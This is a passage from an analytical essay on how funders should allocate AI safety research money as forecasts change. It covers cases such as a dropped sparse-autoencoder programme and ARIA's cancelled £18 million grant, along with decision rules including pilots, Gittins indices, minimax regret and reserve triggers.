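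Other tests had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the method's apparent advantages with simpler techniques, for example in finding poor-quality data. Their companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how promising early results repeatedly disappeared once they compared them with a strong alternative. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this project and DeepMind's, so the two aren't fully independent. Smith and colleagues also cite other researchers' disappointing results in steering models and making them forget information.

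This looks much more like a mistaken estimate than a change in conditions. Linear probes already existed when the team made sparse autoencoders its main focus, and nothing in the following year made the autoencoders worse. A comparison with a simple method could have revealed the problem earlier. The original bet may still have been reasonable, because a small chance of making AI models easy to understand could justify a lot of failed work. Smith and colleagues say the large investment made most sense when such a breakthrough seemed possible, and they now suspect that the field has put too much into the method.

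The team didn't abandon sparse autoencoders completely. They had tested only one task, and a model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept. Sparse autoencoders had also helped them find accidental clues in their data, such as prompts ending in brackets, and newer versions had fixed some known flaws. But the team decided to spend their time on other work, including comparing models with each other, studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length. The company reassigned its own staff, so no grant had to be cancelled, and the team didn't publish what the earlier work had cost.

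The announcement came in March 2025, the month the survey of 105 research areas received its last response, so most respondents had rated interpretability before they could read about the result.

### ARIA's cancelled £18 million grant

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) changed its plans for a different reason. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which began in mid-2024, aims to produce mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely. ARIA originally planned to fund software tools for writing and checking proofs, AI systems specially trained to use those tools, and trials on physical systems such as energy grids.

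ARIA (2025) intended to award one organisation £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, for the whole machine-learning part. It had opened the first phase in April 2025 with a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), and paid a few teams to develop full plans. Applications for the £18 million were due on 1 October.

ARIA then cancelled the competition without choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, programme director David Dalrymple said that leading AI models were improving faster than he had expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he wanted to fund would soon appear anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. When he told colleagues this, the agency's technology chief asked why they didn't stop immediately, which Dalrymple hadn't realised was possible.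 The chief executive agreed to stop soon afterwards.

The interview was published less than eight months after the first call for proposals. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports in her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's proof tools to make them more ambitious and finish them sooner.

ARIA also changed its practical trials, dropping a second round of funding for physical systems and moving its main focus to cybersecurity. It let existing projects finish. It had thought developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, but says events have disproved this. Ammann adds that governments now seem less likely to agree in time to require AI systems to go through a safety-checking process, which the original programme was meant to encourage.

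Faster AI progress lowered the return on one part of the programme and raised it on another. A specially trained AI was worth less if companies would build something similar anyway, but proof-checking tools were worth more because AI was writing far more software for people to verify. A funder that cut its estimate for the whole programme would have missed the increase.

Most of the change fits the right-hand brackets of the opening formula, but ARIA could also have forecast AI progress better. Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations. If his forecasts were unbiased and their errors independent, five models in a row would exceed expectations about 3% of the time. The errors weren't independent, since the models followed one trend, but a forecaster who keeps erring in the same direction should adjust sooner.

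ARIA's account comes from the people who made the decision, and they haven't published a test showing that ordinary AI models acquired the abilities the grant was meant to produce. Even so, cancelling before signing a contract limited the loss to the cost of the first phase and the applicants' time. If ARIA had awarded the money six months earlier, redirecting it would have been much harder.

### How far the inputs have moved since 2022

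In their 2022 model of how fast to spend AI safety money, Cook and Corlouer used $4 billion as the amount reserved for AI safety, with a 90% range of $1–15 billion. They also recorded the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus, which was 2040 as of 6 October 2022. By July 2026, the site's median for the first general AI system was October 2032.

The last two rows of the table convert these dates into a constant annual chance of AGI, then use the earlier formula to value a dollar saved for a year at a 7% return.

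| Input | 2022 model | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's yearly AI safety spending | $80 million (in 2021) | Over $1 billion (planned) |
| Median date for AGI on Metaculus | 2040 | October 2032 |
| Median wait | About 18 years | About 6 years |
| Implied annual chance of AGI | 3.8% | 10.5% |
| Value of a dollar saved for a year | 1.03 | 0.96 |

Under the simple formula, therefore, waiting was better in 2022 and spending is better in 2026. A six-year wait is also shorter than the eight years in the fastest case in Cook and Corlouer's table. In their full model, faster spending was better even with a 2040 median, and the case for it is stronger with an earlier one.

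The later median of 2032 doesn't prove that the 2022 forecast was bad, because that year was well within the range the Metaculus forecasters had considered plausible. In 2022 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 25% chance that it would take until after 2072. They then saw four years of new models before the later forecast. Nobody can score either forecast until AGI arrives, but a funder that set its budget in 2022 and never revised it would now be planning around a date seven or eight years later than the current forecast.

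The funding inputs changed even faster. Cook estimated that capital would grow 20% a year, with a 90% range of 5–40%, based on growth since 2015. But the article's introduction puts the effective altruism movement's capital at about $46 billion at the end of 2021, and its later calculation uses $32.3 billion for October 2022. Weeks later, the collapse of FTX wiped out $17 billion of that, leaving a third of the end-of-2021 total.

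Spending then rose. 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient plans to give more than 12 times as much in 2026 as it gave in 2021, which is growth of about 66% a year. If the original $4 billion had grown by 20% a year for four years and none had been spent, it would have reached $8.3 billion. Coefficient's plan alone would use 12% of that, compared with the 3% or less that funders were spending in 2022. The real percentage is unknown because funders don't publish how much capital they have reserved for AI safety. The money linked to Anthropic could change that percentage again. The pledges, matching funds and charitable shares described earlier total roughly $260 billion for all causes, so directing 6% of them to AI safety would exceed the top of Cook's range.

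Another input, Cook's assumption that research loses 3% of its value a year, was doubtful from the start. He based it on a guess that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, but he spread that loss over 38 years instead of 28. Over 28 years, his guess implies an annual loss of about 4–16%. A lower rate could still be reasonable, since not all safety research was about language models, but a reader could have found the error in 2022.

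### Forecasts that moved in opposite directions

Recent forecasts have moved in both directions. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus median for "weakly general AI" moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028, so the expected wait grew from 20 months to 25. But in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project moved their dates for an automated coder about 18 months earlier.

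These forecasts are about different events. To count as weakly general on Metaculus, a single system must pass a set of tests, including a conversation test in which judges try to tell it from a person, a mathematics exam and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An automated coder is an AI that could do all the programming at a leading AI company without human programmers. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build the coder, but little reason to make one system pass those particular tests. The Metaculus date could slip because nobody has run a qualifying test, even while AI gets better at programming, so both revisions could be correct.

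A funder needs to decide which event matters for each grant. The automated coder forecast is more relevant for estimating when AI could take over the engineering work in safety research. To judge when a project would be too late, the funder needs a date for AI that could cause a catastrophe, which neither forecasting question covers.

Using a different event to estimate when dangerous AI will arrive can reverse the ranking of two projects. In the earlier comparison between a two-year testing project and an eight-year theory project, testing ranked first if the median wait for dangerous AI was under 3.8 years. A funder who used the July 2026 date for weakly general AI would expect a wait of about two years and value testing 2.5 times as much as theory. One who used the site's October 2032 date for the first general AI system would value theory about 1.5 times as much as testing.

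Revisions as large as those in 2026 can also change which work to fund, even if the definition stays the same. A funder who expected dangerous AI in four and a half years and then moved that date 18 months earlier would switch from theory to testing, as would anyone who made the same revision from a median wait of between 3.8 and 5.3 years. If the funder had already given the theory project eight years of money, it would be too late to switch that money to testing.

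## Allocation rules for estimates that will change

The funder in the last example lost its chance to switch because it had committed all its money based on one forecast. A funder that expects its estimates to change can spread its money across areas, test an area before committing to it, choose the budget that limits its worst mistake, or hold some money back.

### Spreading money across areas

In an earlier example, a funder has $100 million for two areas with benefits of a₁ ln x₁ and a₂ ln x₂. It knows that one coefficient is 80 and the other 20, but not which is which. If it gives $80 million to one area and $20 million to the other, it has an even chance of getting the best result or falling 83 units short, for an average shortfall of about 42. An equal split falls only 19 units short whichever area is better. Because returns diminish in both areas, even a funder that is indifferent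 to risk should split the money equally.

This argument applies only to funders large enough to lower returns. In the earlier comparison of Areas A and B, the next dollar did four times as much good in B, and another $10,000 would barely change that. A donor with $10,000 should put it all in B, since splitting it evenly would lose more than a third of the benefit. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* also says that focusing on a single area can make sense for smaller donors.

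Risk aversion is a separate argument, but it is weaker for charity than for personal savings. Coefficient points out that philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy, so a funder can tolerate frequent failure. A commenter on *statistical foundations for worldview diversification* compares a 60% chance of helping two people with the certainty of helping one of them, chosen by a coin toss. A sufficiently risk-averse donor would take the certainty, although both people would prefer the gamble, which gives each a 60% chance of help instead of 50%. The post's author replied that indifference to risk also has absurd consequences, such as paying any price for some lotteries. The dispute may not matter much in AI safety, because a funder who cares only about whether a catastrophe happens does best by making it as unlikely as possible, however much they dislike risk.

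A third reason to diversify is that different approaches may fail for different reasons. Suppose one success is enough to solve a problem, and a funder already supports a project with a 20% chance. A second project with a 20% chance raises the total to 36% if the two are independent, but adds nothing if they depend on the same assumption and would succeed or fail together. In that second case, an independent project with a 10% chance would be a better choice, because it would raise the total to 28%. OpenAI gave a similar reason for contributing to the UK's Alignment Project. According to Business Today, it wanted to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working as AI advances.

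The calculation reverses when a solution needs all of its parts. If making a dangerous model safe requires both a test that detects the problem and a method that fixes it, two half-funded projects may achieve nothing.

### Splitting a budget among worldviews

Coefficient Giving also diversifies among "worldviews", its term for broad sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. Its four current worldviews focus on global health, global catastrophes, scientific progress, and the welfare of both animals and people. It says there may be no common scale for comparing them, so it generally divides money according to how credible it finds each one. It accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard.

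This lets a funder set a budget for preventing catastrophes without deciding how many malaria nets equal one microdoom. It doesn't help divide that budget between interpretability and model testing, because both aim to prevent catastrophes.

Sempere (2023) points out in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed budgets can also waste opportunities. Suppose two worldviews each get $50 million a year, and each measures good by its own standards. The catastrophe worldview's last $1 million does 4 units of good this year and will do 2 next year, while the health worldview's does 2 this year and will do 4 next year. If the health budget lends the catastrophe budget $1 million now and gets it back next year, both worldviews gain 2 units. Sempere regards such trades as a patch on a deeper problem, and would rather estimate the relative value of projects in every area and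 equalise marginal returns across areas and years.

Comparing opportunities across worldviews would require a common scale, which Coefficient doubts exists. A loan between worldviews doesn't need one, because it only requires comparing each worldview's own opportunities in different years. When it was called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient considered treating worldviews as agents that make deals, with more capital going to those that had outstanding opportunities. The difficulty is predicting next year's opportunities well enough to agree on a loan.

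### Dividing effort between short and long timelines

A funder can divide its money in a similar way among possible arrival dates for advanced AI. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single date. He cites Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, which implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A plan suited only to the most likely term would probably be wrong.

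The right split isn't simply proportional to these probabilities, because money may do more good in some cases than in others. If returns within each case are logarithmic, and each project helps in only one case, the best share for a case is proportional to:

probability of the case × good done by a given percentage increase in spending if it happens

With a 28% chance of early arrival, the early case should get 44% of the money if spending does twice as much good there, but only 16% if it does half as much.

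People disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Early arrival would leave others less time to act, so each contribution might matter more. But Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a few people would be less likely to seize power. It suggests that experienced researchers should focus on the early case, while funders have more influence in the 2035 case, since a shortage of skilled people would make it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars by 2027. The paper is presented as a rough note with tentative conclusions.

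Ord recommends that governments and academics give the early arrival of transformative AI more weight than its probability alone would justify. He thinks AI safety professionals already do, and may now be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. His median date is 2038, although Wiblin, who interviewed him in August 2026, reports that Ord can't rule out transformative AI within nine months. Ord gives it a one-in-five chance within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would have if it were sure to be in time. By the same reasoning, he expects projects that need five to ten years to often remain the best option.

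A timeline split works poorly if funders treat all work for the later case as equally urgent. Founding a research field takes years, so delay is harmful, but a short project that is useful only if AI arrives late can wait until the arrival date is clearer.

### Testing an area before committing to it

Staged funding means making a small grant first and using its results to decide whether to make a larger one. Suppose a funder has $10 million and two options. One returns a certain 2 units of benefit per dollar. The other is an uncertain area that has a 30% chance of returning 5 units per dollar and otherwise returns nothing. A $1 million pilot in the uncertain area would show which return is the true one, and the pilot money would earn that return too. The table gives totals in millions of units.

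| Plan | Area returns 5 | Area returns 0 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything on the sure option | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Spend everything on the uncertain area | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| Run the pilot, then choose | 50 | 18 | 27.6 |

The pilot raises the expected total from 20 to 27.6, even though the uncertain area has the lower expected return. This gain is the value of information minus the small expected loss from putting $1 million into the area before knowing whether it works.

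Now suppose there is an even chance that the finding becomes obsolete before the funder spends the other $9 million, perhaps because a new AI model has changed the area. If it does, the chance of a return of 5 is 30% again, so the funder chooses the sure option and gets 18, plus an expected 1.5 from the pilot. Averaging 19.5 and 27.6 gives about 23.6, which is still better than no pilot. The pilot is worthwhile here unless the chance of obsolescence is above 94%.

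Misleading results and delay can reduce a pilot's value just as much. If the pilot is right only 80% of the time, the expected total falls to 23.5, and below 63% accuracy the funder would do better without the pilot. If there is a 37% chance that AI passes a point of no return while the funder waits, the expected total is 17.9, so the funder should spend everything on the sure option immediately. A pilot also reveals little about work that is useless until finished, such as the $20 million verification tool discussed earlier.

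A first stage can also be useful for reasons unrelated to its findings. ARIA's first stage gave the agency time to reconsider and cancel the £18 million machine-learning grant.

### Bandit problems

Mathematicians study such choices as multi-armed bandit problems, named after slot machines. A gambler repeatedly chooses among machines with unknown payouts, and each play earns money and gives information about that machine. The hard part is deciding when to stop trying the others and keep playing the one that looks best.

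For one important version, John Gittins and David Jones found that the gambler can give each machine a score, now called the Gittins index, and always play the machine with the highest. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) explain the index by comparing each uncertain option with an equally attractive certain one. In the pilot example, the funder should run the pilot unless the sure option returns more than about 4.05 per dollar. The uncertain area is as attractive as a sure 4.05, although its expected return is only 1.5, because the funder can stop after $1 million.

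They illustrate this with a problem in which someone pays to open boxes and finally keeps the contents of one. In a funder's terms, suppose it will support a single project and already has one worth 10 units. Investigating project X costs 1 unit and has an even chance of showing that X is worth 14. Investigating Y also costs 1 and has a one-in-five chance of showing that Y is worth 18. Otherwise each is worth nothing. If v is a project's value and c is the cost of investigating it, the index G satisfies:

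expected value of max(v − G, 0) = c

This gives X an index of 12 and Y an index of 13, so the funder should investigate Y first. If it could investigate only one, X would be the better choice, with an expected result of 11 units compared with 10.6 for Y. But Y is a long shot worth checking first because the funder can still fall back on X if the result from Y is disappointing. Starting with Y has an expected result of 11.4 units, compared with 11.3 for starting with X.

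The Gittins index is optimal only if options don't change while unused. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews "restless" bandits, whose options do change while unused. Always choosing the highest index is not optimal in general for these problems. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) adds that the best strategy usually can't be expressed as an index. Computer scientists don't expect any practical method to find the best strategy in every large case, even when all the changes are predictable.

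AI safety research areas are restless in this sense because an unfunded area can become easier to work on when a better model appears, or less valuable when a company does the work anyway. Peter Whittle proposed an approximate rule for such cases, based on the payment that would make leaving a project alone for now as good as working on it. A funder could estimate this payment for each area. It would be small for an AI system that companies will soon build without help, and large for a research team about to break up.

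Findings also go out of date at different speeds. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an example with two coins, where each toss that lands heads pays $1. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and after each toss there is a 99% chance that someone replaces it with another such coin. A player should never try the second coin, because the lesson will almost certainly be useless by the next toss. Thompson sampling, a popular learning method, tries it nearly half the time and earns at most 75 cents a toss instead of 99.

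If a safety funder pays for a pilot that tests a safeguard on one current model, the result may soon stop being useful. Knowing whether a research group can run careful experiments will probably stay useful for longer, so a pilot that shows this may be worth more, even if its immediate results are less impressive.

### Limiting the worst regret

The rules so far use probabilities, which a funder may be unable to justify. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) discusses methods that need only a range of possible outcomes. One is minimax regret, which Gan used to choose compute shares. In the next table, the funder faces the same two options but has no pilot and no idea how likely the uncertain area is to succeed. Regret is how far the funder's return falls short of the best possible return, which is 50 if the uncertain area returns 5 and 20 if it returns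 nothing.

| Share in the uncertain area | Total if it returns 5 | Total if it returns 0 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 50% | 35 | 10 | 15 |
| 60% | 38 | 8 | 12 |
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 20 |

The best choice under this rule is to put 60% in the uncertain area, which limits the funder's largest regret to 12. Funding only one area would raise it to at least 20. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that with two options, minimax regret always favours a mixture when either could be better. Unlike the first argument for diversification, this one works even when returns don't diminish.

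This protection can lower the expected total. If the area's chance of success is 30%, the 60% split has an expected total of 17, compared with 20 for the sure option. The split would be the same if the chance were 1%, so a funder with even weak evidence about the odds gives up some expected value by ignoring that evidence.

The choice also depends on the extreme values. If the uncertain area's highest possible return is 10 instead of 5, its share rises from 60% to 80%. *statistical foundations for worldview diversification* concedes that a funder basically has to invent these upper limits. Manski recommends deriving ranges from data and defensible assumptions, and taking the overlap when several sources estimate the same quantity. In his medical example, ranges of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% for the same survival rate leave 50–60%. Finding an overlap would be difficult in AI safety, where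 participants in Sempere's grant experiment sometimes gave two ranges for the same grant that didn't overlap.

A more basic objection is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose someone adds a third area that returns 3 per dollar if the uncertain area fails and nothing if it succeeds. The best possible total in the case of failure rises from 20 to 30, so any split between the original two areas now carries more regret in that case. Minimax regret then puts only 40% in the uncertain area and 60% in the sure option. The new area gets nothing, but listing it moves $2 million from the uncertain area to the sure option. A grantmaker could therefore get a particular result by choosing which alternatives to list.

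Minimax regret is more useful when experts take a few different models seriously. Manski and two colleagues used it for climate policy, treating each of several credible climate models as possibly correct instead of averaging their predictions. A safety funder could do the same with the spending models of Dickens and of Cook and Corlouer. It should then repeat the calculation with some models or options left out, to see whether the answer changes.

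### A reserve with review dates and triggers

A funder can also commit most of its budget and hold the rest for when conditions change. It sets review dates in advance and writes down what evidence would make it move money. For the earlier choice between testing and theory, one trigger could be a named forecast's median time to dangerous AI falling below 3.8 years. Others could be another funder doubling its spending in an area, or AI agents becoming able to do a grantee's work at half the cost.

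Research on bandit problems with changing rewards supports regular reviews. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, studied three ways to handle old results: starting afresh at regular intervals, using only recent results, and giving older results less weight. If there is a known limit on how much conditions change in total, the worst-case regret from each grows about as slowly as under any possible method. A funder usually doesn't know such a limit, so it has to guess how often to review.

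If a trigger for moving funds is vague, people may argue about whether it has been met just when the funder needs to act. For example, "timelines get shorter" is ambiguous when forecasts of different milestones move in opposite directions, as they did in 2026. A trigger that is too sensitive can also make a funder switch back and forth. To avoid this, the funder could move money to testing when the median wait falls below three years and return it to theory only when the wait rises above five, accepting a slightly worse allocation in between.

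A reserve may still be unspent when advanced AI arrives. Even if there is time to spend it, a reserve has little value unless someone is ready to do so. Coefficient argues that working in several areas lets it redirect money quickly when its views change, partly because it already knows those areas.

Much of the harm from flexible funding falls on grantees. A research group can't easily hire someone for three years if its funder might withdraw after any annual review. If each review has a 20% chance of ending the grant, the money has a 64% chance of lasting into the third year. Good candidates with other offers may refuse the job, and those who accept may choose quick projects that will look good at the next review. Triggers would then make long-term research fail for reasons unrelated to its value.

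A funder can limit this harm by honouring existing grants and applying triggers only to new money. If it keeps 20% of its budget in reserve and spends the rest on three-year grants, a third of which end each year, it could still redirect about 47% of the budget within a year without ending any grant early. If it needs the right to stop a grant early, it could guarantee six months of salaries so that staff have time to find other work.

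### The speed of change and the speed of learning

The best rule depends largely on whether a funder can learn which area is better before the answer changes. The half-life of a pilot's finding is the time in which it has a 50% chance of becoming obsolete. The next table shows how the expected total in the pilot example falls as the funder takes longer to get the result and spend the remaining money. It leaves out the chance that dangerous AI arrives in the meantime.

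| Delay, in half-lives | Chance the finding still applies | Expected total with the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 27.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 23.6 |
| 2 | 25% | 21.5 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 20.5 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 20.0 |

When learning is much faster than change, staged funding works best, because the funder can put nearly all its money into an area it has good reason to prefer. At two or three half-lives, the pilot adds little, and any risk from waiting could cancel the gain. A reserve works better here if the funder can observe the change without a pilot, such as a new model release or another donor entering the field.

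Once conditions change faster than the funder can learn, neither pilots nor reviews help much. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) describes a trade-off between remembering and forgetting. Using more past results reduces random error, but old results may no longer apply. If the total amount of change keeps growing in proportion to time, so does the shortfall from the best choices in hindsight, and no learning rule can eliminate it. The funder then has to diversify using whatever probabilities it can defend, or use minimax regret if it can defend none.

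These speeds differ even within AI safety. Anthropic's agents tested training methods against benchmarks within 48 hours, so a funder could run several rounds of pilots of such work before the next major model appeared. Sempere reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's small grants only after two years, and AI forecasts can change a lot in that time. For an eight-year theory project, the funder may learn almost nothing decisive before it has to choose, so it would do better to decide how much money it can afford to commit for the full eight years and not reallocate it.
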